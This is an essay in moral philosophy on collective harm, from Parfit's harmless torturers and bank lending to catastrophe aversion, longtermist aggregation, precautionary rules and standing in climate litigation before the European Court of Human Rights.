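Many people find the idea of unnoticeable pain absurd, but it is hard to do without. Suppose a thousand wounded men lie thirsty in the desert, and a thousand people can each pour a pint of water into a cart for the men to share equally. Once a hundred people have poured, each further pint gives every man an extra thousandth of a pint, which he won't notice. If a change that nobody notices can't relieve thirst at all, the next pint does nothing, nor does the one after that, and so on up to the last. A man who drank a whole pint would then be no less thirsty than if he had drunk a tenth of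 one. (Someone could avoid this by denying that "at least as bad as" carries over from one step to the next, but that is odd too.)

Parfit's other explanation is that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together make people suffer, as long as the agent knows this and believes that enough others will act. On this view, each torturer acts wrongly even if he harms nobody by himself.

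The two explanations have different implications for a torturer who acts alone. His victims are already in pain from natural causes, about as much as five hundred turns would produce, and he adds one turn to each. He isn't part of a group, so his act is wrong only under the first explanation. Parfit was at first inclined to think that he acts wrongly. McMahan reports in *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* that Parfit was more definite in a 1987 reprint, because he couldn't see why it should matter whether the rest of the pain came from other people or from nature.

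An explanation that relies on groups also has to specify who belongs to them. Parfit's answer is the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. Without the word "smallest", he points out, the group could include people who had nothing to do with the harm, such as Fred Astaire. But there is often more than one smallest group. Suppose a hundred banks lend recklessly, and eighty would have been enough to cause a crash. Any twenty-one of them could have prevented it by holding back, so each bank can say that twenty-one others could have prevented the crash without its help. In cases like this, Parfit appeals to what each agent had reason to believe at the time.

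McMahan rejects both explanations. He imagines a thousand people who each give a barely noticeable shock to a thousand victims, with no victim in common. A million people feel a faint annoyance for eight hours, and nobody suffers agony. Each of the thousand who give shocks causes as much pain in total as a Harmless Torturer whose shocks are equally mild, but McMahan thinks what they do is much less bad, and would be even if each had five thousand victims. In his view, the torturer's act is so wrong because he knowingly adds to a very grave harm to particular people, whether the rest of that harm comes from accomplices or from insect bites.

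McMahan's account suits a defender of individual rights best, since every victim can complain that every torturer added to their agony. It also explains why helping to ruin someone is worse than spreading the same loss thinly over a whole country. But McMahan assumes that victims can feel each shock, if only barely, so he doesn't answer the torturer who insists that his shock added nothing.

### Kagan's thresholds

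Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argues that no such torturer could exist. He is defending consequentialism, the view that acts are right or wrong only because of their results. He starts with a butcher who orders a new crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most customers don't affect the order, but a customer who doesn't know how many others will come has a 1 in 25 chance of causing farmers to raise and kill 25 more chickens. On average, her purchase causes them to raise and kill one more chicken, just as if the butcher reordered after every sale.

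Whether any one customer made a difference depends on how many people bought a chicken. If exactly 75 did, the butcher would have ordered one crate fewer if any one of them had stayed away. If 67 did, the butcher would still have ordered two crates with one customer fewer.

Kagan argues that the torture machine must have thresholds too. With no switches on, the victim says he isn't in pain, and with all thousand on, he says he is. If every setting felt exactly like the one before it, his answer could never change, so at some point one more switch must make him feel worse.

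Suppose the pain rises in 20 noticeable steps, at unknown settings that differ from victim to victim. Each torturer then has a 20 in 1,000 chance of causing a step in any given victim. Across 1,000 victims he causes 20 steps on average, which is one person's full agony, so his expected harm equals the harm he used to inflict on his single victim.

This is a good reason for him not to press the button, but it gives a strange account of whom he wrongs. Since all thousand torturers press their buttons, a torturer makes a noticeable difference to a victim only if one of that victim's steps comes at the thousandth switch. That will be true of about 20 victims, and every torturer makes a noticeable difference to each of them. The other 980 or so are in the same agony, but no torturer makes a noticeable difference to any of them. If rights protect people only against noticeable differences, these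 victims have no claim against anyone. They can complain only that each torturer exposed them to a 1 in 50 chance of worse pain, and that complaint requires a right against risk.

Budolfson objects to relying on averages. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), a blog post, describes his argument that supply chains contain buffers, and that someone who knows about them may be confident she is far from any threshold. If wholesalers usually absorb small changes in demand, the customer's chance of affecting a crate might be 1 in 1,000, and her purchase would kill only a fortieth of a chicken on average. But if a million fewer purchases would save about a million chickens, then some customers must be closer to a threshold than the average suggests. Someone who can't tell which kind of customer she is should use the average. Banks have even less reason to assume they are far from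 a threshold, because quiet years tend to precede crises.

### Nefsky on helping

The philosopher Julia Nefsky replied to Kagan in the same journal in 2011. She argued that the boundary between more and less pain may be vague, so that no single switch takes the victim across it. If a thousand cards shade from red to orange, someone naming their colours has to stop saying "red" somewhere, even though no two neighbouring cards look different to him. He might stop at card 480 today and card 510 tomorrow. Likewise, a change in the torture victim's answer may not mean that he feels any worse.

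Gunnemyr also argues in *Making a vague difference* that if only perceptible differences matter, crossing a threshold needn't cause a harm that matters. Kagan suggests that a victim who can't tell settings 66 and 67 apart by comparing them directly may still find that 67 feels different from no current and 66 doesn't. Gunnemyr replies that such indirect comparisons aren't always possible.

Nefsky's objection seems strong for pain, which has vague boundaries, but it is weaker for famine and financial collapse. A child survives or dies, and a shop goes bankrupt or stays open, so thresholds exist even if nobody can find them.

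Nefsky calls the wider difficulty "the Problem of Collective Harm", and her solution doesn't depend on thresholds. In *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017) she argues that an act can help to bring about an outcome that would have been the same without it. The act must be able to form part of the cause, and when the person acts, it must still be possible that the outcome won't come about, partly because too few people act that way. A pint poured into the cart helps the thirsty men if the cart is half-empty, because they might still go thirsty for lack of pints, but not if it is already full. Similarly, a bank that turns down a reckless loan helps to prevent a crash if the crash is still avoidable and might happen partly because too few banks refuse such loans.

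This explains why "it would have happened anyway" is often a poor excuse, but it doesn't establish how much profit the bank should give up to help. The bank can also have a reason to help prevent a crash without owing that help to the pensioner. She may think badly of a bank that didn't help, but she needs a further argument to show that it violated her rights.

Nefsky also asks what consequentialists should think if each torturer gets a clear benefit from pressing his button. *When is Inefficacy Objectionable* (2020), another post on the same blog, replies that the consequentialists' answer is at least consistent. If the benefit outweighs the pain that one press adds, they should accept the combined result too, and if it doesn't, each press is wrong. But then enough pleasure for the torturers could justify torturing a thousand people, which a right against torture is supposed to rule out.

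### Endörfer on reckless loans

Endörfer, in *On the Wrongfulness of Bank Contributions to Financial Crises*, wants to explain what is wrong with a single risky loan without allowing that kind of trade. In his example, a bank lends $1 million, secured on land, to a car-parts supplier that is already deep in debt. The loan slightly raises the chance that the bank will be unable to pay its own debts, and so the chance of a crisis. Many other banks make similar loans, and a crisis follows. His argument runs roughly as follows:

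1. Together, the banks that make such loans expose outsiders to a risk of severe harm.
2. Each loan contributes causally to what the banks do together.
3. If an act contributes to exposing outsiders to such a risk, there is some reason to consider it wrong.
4. So there is some reason to consider each loan wrong, though other reasons may outweigh it.

Endörfer assumes the second premise and leaves it to other philosophers to explain how such small contributions can count as causes. Kagan and Nefsky disagree on this point, so Endörfer's conclusion depends on how that disagreement is resolved. Kagan's answer seems good enough for lending, because a bank that makes a loan likely to default takes on some extra risk of failing.

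He accepts that banks differ from the torturers in several ways. Some banks contribute much more to the risk than others, so there is a stronger reason to condemn their loans. Banks also have different businesses and interests, and their lending may do some good. A defender of the banks might say that the benefits of easy credit outweigh the harm from crises, so he concludes only that there is some reason against each loan.

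Endörfer also considers the popular explanation that the bankers were greedy. Suppose one bank hires ethics counsellors, who rid it of greed and carelessness, and then approves the loan after long deliberation. Another bank is still greedy but fails to approve the loan out of incompetence. Only the first bank adds to the danger. Someone might object that a truly virtuous bank would have refused the loan. But if it would have refused because of the danger to outsiders, then that danger already explains why the loan is wrong. Endörfer's doctoral thesis, *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2022), similarly concludes that crises result from "business as usual" rather than from a few bad actors, and that there are few good reasons to hold consumers morally responsible for them.

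Adding up everyone's gains and losses can also give the wrong answer. Suppose a lending boom gives four billion people an extra dollar a month and leaves half a million people in extreme poverty. The gains come to $48 billion a year, or $96,000 for each person left in poverty, so an aggregationist might approve of the boom. Endörfer prefers to compare one impoverished person's loss with one other person's extra dollar a month, as contractualists do.

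Endörfer also argues that the loss should be judged ex post, without discounting it for being unlikely. For example, a loan might save a firm's employees from losing three months' wages but give every resident of the country a one in a million chance of falling into poverty if a crisis came. The ex ante test permits the loan. In a country of 60 million, however, a crisis would make about 60 people poor, and he thinks each of them would have a stronger complaint than an employee who missed three months' pay. He proposes reducing the risk where possible and offsetting the rest with benefits for the people most exposed to it, including affordable credit and welfare programmes that cushion their losses. On this view the wrong is still done to individuals, since each person at risk can ask what she got in return.

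*The Moral Mathematics and Responsibilities of Financial Crises* compares the traders of 2008, who couldn't see data on the whole market, to torturers in a version of Parfit's case who each believe they are the only one pressing a button. It blames the traders' firms, which could have gathered such data, and argues that they ought to monitor how much their staff add to systemic risk. The traders' lack of data is a good reason not to blame most of them, but blaming firms instead doesn't solve Parfit's problem, because most firms were also one contributor among thousands.

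### The paralysis problem

If exposing an outsider to a small risk of grave harm wrongs her, people wrong others constantly in ordinary life. Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year and kill roughly 7,000 pedestrians, so a ten-mile trip has about a 1 in 43 million chance of killing someone on foot. Farmers who spray their crops or drive tractors on public roads also endanger strangers. If every one of those strangers has a right not to be exposed to the risk and none has waived it, farmers must stop farming, and people will starve because farmers respected their rights. Philosophers call this the paralysis problem.

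This is a serious problem for Endörfer's view of banks, because one loan may add no more to a pensioner's danger than one car trip adds to a pedestrian's. In 2025 he addressed the problem as it applies to climate change in *Human Rights Against Climate Risks and the Problem of Paralysis*. The problem is worse for greenhouse gases, because almost everyone emits them and the people at risk live all over the world.

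The simplest solution is a threshold, so that people have a right only against risks above a certain size. Parfit explains why applying a threshold to each act is dangerous. Suppose nuclear engineers ignore any part that has a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe on a given day. With 500 reactors and 200 such parts in each, there would be a catastrophe about every ten days. He concludes that we shouldn't ignore even a tiny chance when the stakes are very high or people will take it very many times.

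It would be safer to apply the threshold to the total risk each person faces from everyone else. A pedestrian could then object if traffic as a whole became too dangerous. But no single driver would have pushed her risk over the threshold, so the wrong would belong to the drivers as a group, or to a government that failed to control them, unless some rule divided the wrong among individual drivers.

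A German court has considered such a rule. In 2015 Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, sued the energy company RWE because a swollen glacial lake threatened to flood his home. He asked RWE to pay 0.47% of the cost of protection, equal to its estimated share of the world's industrial emissions. In May 2025 the court in Hamm accepted that a large emitter could in principle owe such a share. It dismissed his claim because an expert had estimated about a 1% chance of a flood reaching his house within thirty years. The court considered whether the total risk to his house was large enough, not whether RWE alone had made a noticeable difference. If the risk had been large enough, he could have had a claim against each large emitter for its share.

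Another approach is a fair exchange of risks. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that this right can be overridden when the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. A pedestrian is exposed to risk from other people's cars, but she benefits from ambulances and deliveries and may drive herself. Farming easily meets Hansson's condition because everyone eats. The duty is still owed to each person, since the system has to benefit her and not just people on average.

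This seems the best of the proposals, because it permits driving but condemns the lending boom that ruins half a million people to make money for others. It also explains what is unfair about climate change. The average American emits about 14 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from fossil fuels, and the average person in Chad emits far less than one. A herder in Chad whose cattle die in a drought made worse by warming has had little in return for the risk. It is less clear who has wronged him. A defender of the proposal could say that everyone who emits more than a fair share has wronged him, but people would first have to agree on what a fair share is.

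The last proposal, which Nozick considered, is to let people take risks with others as long as they compensate anyone they harm. Drivers could also pay for the risk in advance. At $13.2 million per death, the figure American transport officials use, a driver would pay about 31 cents for the risk of killing a pedestrian on a ten-mile trip, and the money could go into a fund for victims' families. But no payment compensates the dead, and a bereaved family would deal with the fund rather than the driver who killed their relative.

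The law can also let victims claim compensation from each contributor to a harm. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), Britain's highest court heard claims over workers who had breathed asbestos in several jobs and later developed mesothelioma, a cancer. Doctors could not tell which employer's asbestos had caused the cancer, but the judges allowed claims against any employer who had negligently and materially increased a worker's risk.

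Governments have avoided accepting a similar duty for the climate. In 2022 they agreed to set up a fund for countries that suffer loss and damage from climate change, but the following year they stated that the fund does not involve liability or compensation. It may give the herder some help, though no contributor has admitted owing him anything.

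## Risks that strike everyone or no one

A drought, a run on the banks or an invasion threatens many people at once, so either many of them suffer or nobody does. People who agree on how much each person's risk matters can still disagree about whether it matters morally that the deaths would happen together. If it does, both a test applied to one person at a time and a count of expected deaths will miss part of what makes a catastrophe bad.

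### Two sisters and one patrol

Suppose two sisters have to flee a besieged town by night. There are two roads out, and every night a patrol picks one at random and kills anyone it meets there. If the sisters take the same road on the same night, both die or neither does. If they take different roads on the same night, exactly one dies. If they leave on different nights, their risks are independent.

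| Plan | Chance nobody dies | Chance one dies | Chance both die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same road, same night | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Different nights | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Different roads, same night | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Under every plan, each sister has a one-half chance of dying, and the expected number of deaths is one. The plans therefore rank equally both on an ex ante test, which depends only on each sister's prospects, and on a simple expected total.

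An ex post test can distinguish between the two plans. If the sisters take different roads, one of them is certain to die, and her complaint counts in full. If they share a road, each possible death has only a one-half chance. An ex post contractualist who discounts complaints by the probability of the harm would therefore send them down the same road, even though that plan is more likely to kill them both.

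The sisters may well agree, since neither wants to outlive the other. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, recall Schelling's advice to a family of four that must fly and can choose among four aircraft, one of which is defective, though nobody knows which. He thought they should fly together, so that nobody is left to grieve. But the sisters' parents, waiting across the border, might want them to separate so that at least one daughter lives. The American president and vice-president travel separately for a similar reason. All these preferences depend on how the deaths would affect the survivors, and a fuller calculation could count grief or a leaderless government as further harm. It is harder to say whether, apart from such effects, it matters that the deaths happen together.

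### Fair shares and large accidents

*Equity and Public Risk* (Keeney, 1980) showed that a preference for sharing risk fairly conflicts with a wish to avoid catastrophes. Suppose two relief drivers work on separate routes, and their risks are independent. One has an 80% chance of being killed and the other a 20% chance, so the expected number of deaths is one, and the chance that both die is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%. If they share the dangerous trips equally, each has a 50% chance of being killed. The expected number of deaths is still one, but the chance that both die rises to 25%, and the chance that neither dies also rises from 16% to 25%.

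Whenever two drivers face independent risks of death with a fixed sum, the chance that both die is greatest when the risks are equal, because that chance is the product of the two risks. So anyone who always prefers to share risk more fairly must also prefer a wider spread in the number of deaths. Someone who is averse to catastrophes prefers a narrower spread, and would leave one driver with most of the danger.

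Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017) point out in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* that the conflict depends on the risks being independent. In one of their examples, one person has a 1/2 chance of dying, another has a 1/4 chance, and there is a 1/8 chance that both die. A policy that gives each of them a 3/8 chance of dying can leave the chance that both die at 1/8, raise it to 3/8 or cut it to zero, depending on how it links their risks. The sisters who take different roads also have equal risks and no chance of dying together.

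A government can sometimes treat people fairly and also protect them from catastrophe. It could encourage two districts to plant crops that are equally likely to fail but fail in different weather. It can't separate the risks this way for a danger like nuclear war, which could reach every district at once.

### Are people averse to catastrophes?

Economists call people catastrophe averse if they prefer a narrower spread of deaths when the expected number is the same. Rheinberger and Treich show that several standard rules for judging policies are neutral about the spread. Adding up everyone's welfare and giving extra weight to people with poor prospects both rank the sisters' plans equally, and cost-benefit analysis is also neutral.

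The economist Marc Fleurbaey proposed a rule that isn't neutral. It replaces each unequal outcome with an equal one that would be just as good, then takes the average. If life scores 1 and death scores 0, one sister living while the other dies might be only as good as both having 0.25. Separate roads would then score 0.25 and the same road 0.5, so the rule favors the same road. It would still favor the same road if separate roads cut each sister's risk of death from 50% to 40%, with a 20% chance that neither died, because separate roads would score only 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1, or 0.4. This is hard to accept, because both sisters would be safer on separate roads.

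Surveys show little general aversion to catastrophes. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies published between 1981 and 2012. In 13 of them, most people accepted or preferred the option with the wider range of possible death tolls. In three, most people were averse to it, and the other three results were mixed. For example, Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes asked 222 people about the London Underground in 1995. 20% thought that 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67% thought the separate accidents were worse.

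Answers to such questions vary between studies and with the wording, however. In one study, 100 of 118 people preferred the certain death of one unidentified person in a group of 100 to an independent 1% risk for each of them. When other researchers repeated the question, 42 of 53 people preferred to share the risk. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One would save exactly 200 people, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The certain result was chosen by 72% of people when the options were described in terms of lives saved, but by only 22% when they were described in terms of deaths.

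Some of the studies probably measured a taste for fairness. L. Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin asked 53 people how to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. Equal doses would give everyone a 10% chance of dying. Double doses for the 50 northerners would cut their chance to 5% but leave the 50 southerners at 15%. All but one chose equal doses. The review counts this as accepting catastrophe because, as Keeney's result implies, equal doses widen the spread of possible death tolls. But the standard deviation rises only from 2.96 deaths to 3.00, which nobody would notice. The participants also said that the plan they chose was fairer, which is a much likelier reason for their choice.

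Most of the questions also involved fewer than 1,000 deaths, so they reveal little about what people think of a famine that empties a country. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares three problems, each with 200 expected deaths:

- a one in a million chance that 200 million people die;
- a 50% chance that 400 people die;
- the certain death of 200 people.

He would deal first with the danger to 200 million people, about two thirds of the US population when he wrote, because he thinks their deaths would harm society much more than a million times as much as 200 deaths would. This seems right, since the survivors would lack farmers, doctors and a working government, and many more of them would die. This further harm is a reason to give catastrophes extra weight, even if it doesn't matter in itself whether deaths happen together.

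Some regulators already give extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once. Dutch guidelines for hazardous plants tolerate accidents that kill at least ten people once in 100,000 years, but those that kill at least a hundred only once in ten million years. An accident that kills ten times as many people therefore has to be a hundred times rarer.

### Ten patients or a hundred million people

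Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, argues that people who limit how far complaints can be added together have surprisingly little reason to prevent catastrophes. Her target is longtermism, the view that we should often give priority to the very far future because so many people may live in it. She sets aside the non-identity problem and assumes that future people can have complaints like anyone else.

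In her example, a philanthropist called Arthur can pay to treat ten patients who will otherwise die and who will almost certainly survive if he helps, or he can fund AI security research that would make a catastrophe less likely in a country of 100 million people. The research would halve each person's risk of dying in the catastrophe, from one in a million to one in two million. Expected deaths would fall from 100 to 50, so the research would save 50 lives on average, 40 more than the treatment. But it would never save exactly 50 people, because the catastrophe either kills all 100 million or doesn't happen. There is a one in two million chance that Arthur's money prevents it.

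An ex ante contractualist compares one patient's near-certain death with one citizen's 1 in 2 million chance of dying, and so treats the patients. Limited aggregation allows the citizens' complaints to be added together only if they are relevant to a patient's death, which depends on what a person may refuse to give up for a stranger. Curran imagines Harry, who sees a child choking on the far side of a fairly dangerous road. Harry must cross to help her, despite a very small chance that a car will kill him. By the same test, a citizen's tiny risk isn't relevant to a patient's death, so even 100 million such risks are given no weight against it.

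The ex post view would favor the research if the citizens' risks were independent. About a hundred citizens would then die without the research and about fifty with it, and fifty deaths outweigh ten. But the risks are correlated, so an ex post contractualist has to consider 100 million possible deaths and discount each complaint by 99.99995%, which leaves each one far weaker than a patient's. Limited aggregation doesn't support the research either, because nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a 1 in 2 million chance of her own death. Nor can Arthur defend the research by telling the patients that others would have died if he had treated them, since he is almost certain that nobody would have.

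Moreno (2022), in *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?*, reaches a similar conclusion from the stricter view that the number of people affected never matters. She thinks this view favours the near and medium term, because our actions are more likely to make a difference there.

### How much the risk falls

One objection is that many catastrophes are far likelier than one in a million. Curran replies that what matters is how much an action reduces the risk. People today may only be able to change the chances of a likely disaster slightly, especially if it lies thousands of years ahead. She allows exceptions for reliable measures, such as leaving money in trust, and says that future people who would be very badly off may have stronger complaints.

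This answers the objection, but it makes her argument depend on how effective each project is. Suppose the research cut the risk from 20% to 10%. A contractualist who never aggregates would still treat the patients, because each citizen gains only ten percentage points. But Harry surely needn't cross a road that has a 10% chance of killing him, so the citizens' complaints would be relevant. Together they would count as ten million deaths, and a supporter of limited aggregation would fund the research. Her argument is therefore much weaker against grain reserves or ceasefire talks, which can sometimes change the chance of a famine or a war by several percentage points.

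### Pooling many projects

The reasoning that favoured Arthur's patients has more awkward results in ordinary disaster planning. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran describes a city of ten million people beneath a volcano with a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing them all. An engineering project would remove the danger, saving 5,000 lives on average, but the same money could save Donald, a patient elsewhere who will otherwise die. By that reasoning, the government should save Donald. Curran admits that this is very hard to accept, since governments seem obliged to guard against such disasters.

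Her main reply is to judge a whole programme of projects instead of one project at a time. A government that protects enough cities can expect to save one of them eventually, and the people who would have died there have strong ex post complaints in favour of the programme. She thinks this reply won't work for projects like Arthur's, because a programme would need too many of them before it could expect one to succeed.

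The numbers partly support her. If the projects are independent, a government would need about 9.2 million like Arthur's for a 99% chance that at least one makes the difference. It would need about 9,200 like the one at the volcano, which is a thousand times fewer but still more than any government is likely to carry out.

Curran adds that defences against natural disasters become more likely to save lives as time passes. We know that they work and are unsure only about the disaster, whereas we don't know whether efforts to influence the far future will work at all. This difference is real, but if the volcano's yearly risk is 0.05%, a defence that lasted a thousand years would still have only a 39% chance of being needed.

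She raises two further difficulties. The first is that a programme with a 70% chance of saving lives seems well worth having, but a complaint discounted by 30% for the chance of failure is weaker than Donald's. Limited aggregation can solve this, because a 70% chance of death is clearly serious enough to be weighed against a certain death. The second, which is harder to solve, is that a useless project could be justified as part of a programme that works as a whole. She doesn't solve this within the programme approach, which is one reason she also looks for a way to justify projects singly.

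Pooling projects makes no difference to an ex ante contractualist if each project protects a different city, because each resident's risk still falls by only 0.05 percentage points. Pooling helps if the same people benefit from many projects, since a hundred precautions of that size would cut each citizen's risk by about five percentage points. Each citizen could then object to a principle that always put the next patient first, just as a worker can object to a principle that lets banks make any number of risky deals.

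### Does a shared danger weaken a complaint?

Curran's ex post argument oddly favours the research when the risks are independent but not when they are correlated. In both cases, each citizen has the same one in a million chance of dying, and the research halves it. A citizen could ask why her case for protection should be weaker because all her neighbours would die with her. Sunstein thinks the same fact makes protecting her more urgent.

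Curran replies that an average matters morally only when it shows what will probably happen, and so what we can say to the people we don't help. Arthur can tell the patients that about fifty people will live because of his choice if the risks are independent, but not if they are correlated. This explains why her verdicts differ, but it is a better answer to the patients than to the citizen, whose own prospects haven't changed.

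Someone who wants to protect the citizens might follow Francis, who would first decide which complaints are relevant and only then discount them for probability. The citizens' complaints are about death, so they would be relevant, and together they would outweigh the patients' complaints.

Curran objects, much as Lazar does, that this would forbid too much. An airline could not use a new flight path that saved many passengers time if it created a tiny risk of a plane falling on the only inhabitant of a remote island. The objection is less damaging in Arthur's case, where lives are at stake on both sides, but a supporter of Francis's rule would need to explain the difference.

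Curran doesn't claim that this refutes longtermism. Some readers will give up their doubts about aggregation rather than longtermism, and she suspects that no consistent theory can both respect those doubts and let us attend to catastrophes. Her argument seems strongest as a reason to think that governments can't plan for disasters by considering individual complaints alone, a conclusion Scanlon could accept.

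### Precautionary rules

Many governments have adopted some form of the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that they may act against a serious danger before it is proven. They can apply it without adding up complaints or knowing the odds. In its strongest form, the principle forbids anything that might cause serious harm. Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that this form is useless because it forbids every option, including doing nothing. A new crop might spread a disease, for example, but banning it might leave people hungry.

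The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a narrower version in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He would choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule called maximin, but only under conditions that he largely took from Rawls:

1. The people deciding have no reliable probabilities.
2. They care little about gains beyond what the safest option guarantees.
3. The other options could lead to outcomes that they can hardly accept.
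4. The threats they are considering are realistic.

Suppose a country can plant one high-yield potato variety everywhere or several varieties that yield less. Nobody can say how likely a blight is, but it could destroy the whole crop if there is only one variety. Ireland's poor relied heavily on a single variety in the 1840s, and about a million people died after blight struck. If the mixed varieties would feed everyone, then under Gardiner's rule the country should plant them. But if people are already going hungry, they care a great deal about the extra potatoes, so the rule's second condition fails.

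The rule would not require Arthur to fund the research, because he knows the odds. Real donors and governments rarely know the odds, so the rule may apply to many actual catastrophes. Critics can object that the fourth condition brings probabilities back in, since calling a threat unrealistic is a judgement about how likely it is. They are right, but a planner can take blight seriously and dismiss an attack by dragons without putting a number on either.

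A more serious objection is that precautions can themselves cause catastrophes. Rheinberger and Treich give the example of geo-engineering, deliberately altering the climate to counter global warming. If a country cooled the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere and then had to stop suddenly, temperatures could rise very fast. The 2003 invasion of Iraq is another example. The American government defended it partly as a precaution against weapons that turned out not to exist, and the war and its aftermath killed well over 100,000 civilians.

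Gardiner's conditions exclude some of these cases. If every option has a worst outcome that people can hardly accept, no option guarantees them enough to make further gains unimportant, so his rule gives no clear answer. Sunstein's more flexible approach would let governments use maximin for some catastrophes whose probabilities nobody can estimate. When governments can estimate the probabilities, he would let them pay more than the expected loss to avoid a catastrophe, as people do when they buy insurance. In both cases, he wants governments to consider the precaution's costs and the dangers it creates.

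For example, suppose a hostile country has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a war that kills a million people, and a government counts deaths in a catastrophe double. The government would count the expected loss of 100 deaths as 200, so it would choose peace talks that removed the danger over a hospital programme that saves 150 lives. But a preventive attack with a 1 in 5,000 chance of setting off an equally deadly war has an expected loss of 200 deaths. The government would have to count these as 400 and reject the attack. Extra weight for catastrophes supports a precaution only if the government gives the same weight to catastrophes the precaution might cause.

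When nobody can estimate either danger, a government can still favour precautions that make people less likely to suffer losses at the same time. Mixed crops and separate grain stores add expense in ordinary years, but they are unlikely to create a new risk of mass starvation.

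## Who may complain when everyone is affected

If a government neglects cheap precautions against a disaster, the people in danger may want a court to step in. But most courts hear only people who have standing, the legal entitlement to bring a case. A person usually gets standing by showing that the government has harmed her or put her in particular danger. When a harm falls on the whole population, there may be no one with standing to complain. European judges faced this problem in cases about climate change and the Greek debt crisis, and they disagreed about how to solve it.

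### Why courts turn the public away

Some countries allow an *actio popularis*, a case that any member of the public may bring for the general good. India's Supreme Court had relaxed its rules on standing by the 1980s, which is why a civil liberties group could bring the petition about hunger and grain stocks in 2001.

Most courts are stricter, for some good reasons. Someone who has suffered a loss can tell the judges exactly what happened, while a campaigner with nothing at stake may argue badly and leave a precedent that hurts the real victims. Judges also have no mandate to set taxes or energy policy. If anyone could sue over any law, people who had lost a vote in parliament could fight it again in court.

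But a strict rule can protect the worst policies. In 1973 the US Supreme Court let a group of law students challenge higher railway freight charges that they said would discourage recycling. It reasoned that if judges turned away injured people because many others were also injured, "the most injurious and widespread Government actions could be questioned by nobody". (The court has since become stricter.)

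### The Swiss women and their association

In 2016 four elderly Swiss women and an association of older women asked their government to cut greenhouse gas emissions faster. The authorities refused, and the Swiss courts declined to examine whether the policy was adequate. The women then applied to the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against 46 states under the European Convention on Human Rights. The convention requires applicants to claim that they are victims of a violation.

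The European Court of Human Rights, in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), set two conditions that individuals must meet to have victim status in a case about climate policy:

1. The applicant must be highly exposed to the effects of climate change, so that what the government does or fails to do has significant consequences for her.
2. She must have a pressing need for individual protection, because there are no adequate measures to reduce the harm.

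The court called this threshold "especially high", and none of the four women met it. The oldest, Ruth Schaub, had a pacemaker and had collapsed in her doctor's waiting room on a hot day in 2015. She died before the judgment. Another had heart trouble and spent hot days indoors with the blinds down, and a third had asthma and chronic lung disease. The fourth also had asthma but had never seen a doctor about the heat.

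The judges accepted that heatwaves kill older people and had made these women's lives worse, but belonging to a vulnerable group wasn't enough to let them complain as individuals. They found that none of the women had a critical condition that she couldn't ease through the measures available in Switzerland or reasonable precautions of her own. This is awkward, because a woman who copes by staying indoors all summer weakens her own case.

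The association, which had more than 2,000 members with an average age of 73, did have standing. To have standing, an association must be lawfully established or entitled to act in the country, have the purpose of defending the human rights of its members or other people there, and be genuinely qualified to represent people whom climate change threatens. It does not have to show that any of these people would pass the test for individuals.

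The court found, by 16 votes to one, that Switzerland had violated Article 8 of the convention, the right to respect for private and family life. It interpreted the article as giving individuals a right to effective protection from the serious effects of climate change on their health and quality of life. Governments have little freedom over whether to aim for adequate emissions cuts, but a lot over how to achieve them.

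Switzerland had aimed to cut its emissions by 20% between 1990 and 2020, but cut them by about 11%. Its government had noted in 2009 that rich countries needed to cut theirs by 25 to 40%. Voters rejected a stronger law in 2021, and when the judges examined Swiss law in February 2024, it contained no target for 2025 to 2030. Switzerland also had not set a carbon budget, the total amount it could still emit. The association had calculated that an equal share per person would give the country 440 million tonnes from 2020, for a 67% chance of keeping global warming to 1.5°C. Even with the planned cuts, Switzerland would use this up by about 2034.

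The court also rejected the argument that one small country makes no difference. A state is responsible for its own share, and nobody has to prove that the harm would have been avoided if the state had acted. It is enough that reasonable measures would have had "a real prospect of altering the outcome or mitigating the harm". This is close to Nefsky's view that an act can help without making the difference on its own.

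### Is the strictness justified?

Climate change affects everyone to some degree, so the court said that letting anyone with a genuine interest apply would risk people using the courts to rewrite general policy. It also saw a danger that if hardly anyone could apply, even obvious government failures would escape review. As a compromise, it let associations sue. The judges thought this suited cases that are complex and expensive, and that partly concern younger and future people who have little say in today's decisions.

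Lumerding and Maurer argue in Verfassungsblog's *Procedural Rights in Climate Cases Before the ECtHR* (2026) that the European Court of Human Rights misapplied the idea of an *actio popularis*, a case brought by someone who doesn't claim to be personally affected. A woman made ill by heatwaves is personally affected, even if many other people are too. The court doesn't normally ask whether an applicant has suffered differently from others. Lumerding and Maurer suspect it was worried about its workload, since it assigned 31,800 applications to judges in 2025.

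The court already has a way to deal with large numbers of victims. In 2004 it decided the case of Jerzy Broniowski, a Polish man who had never received full compensation for property his family lost when Poland's borders moved. Nearly 80,000 people were in a similar position. The judges still accepted that he was a victim, told Poland to solve the problem for everyone, and put the other applications on hold. They could presumably do the same with heatwaves. This would reduce the number of judgments but not the risk of judges taking over climate policy, which seems to me the stronger worry.

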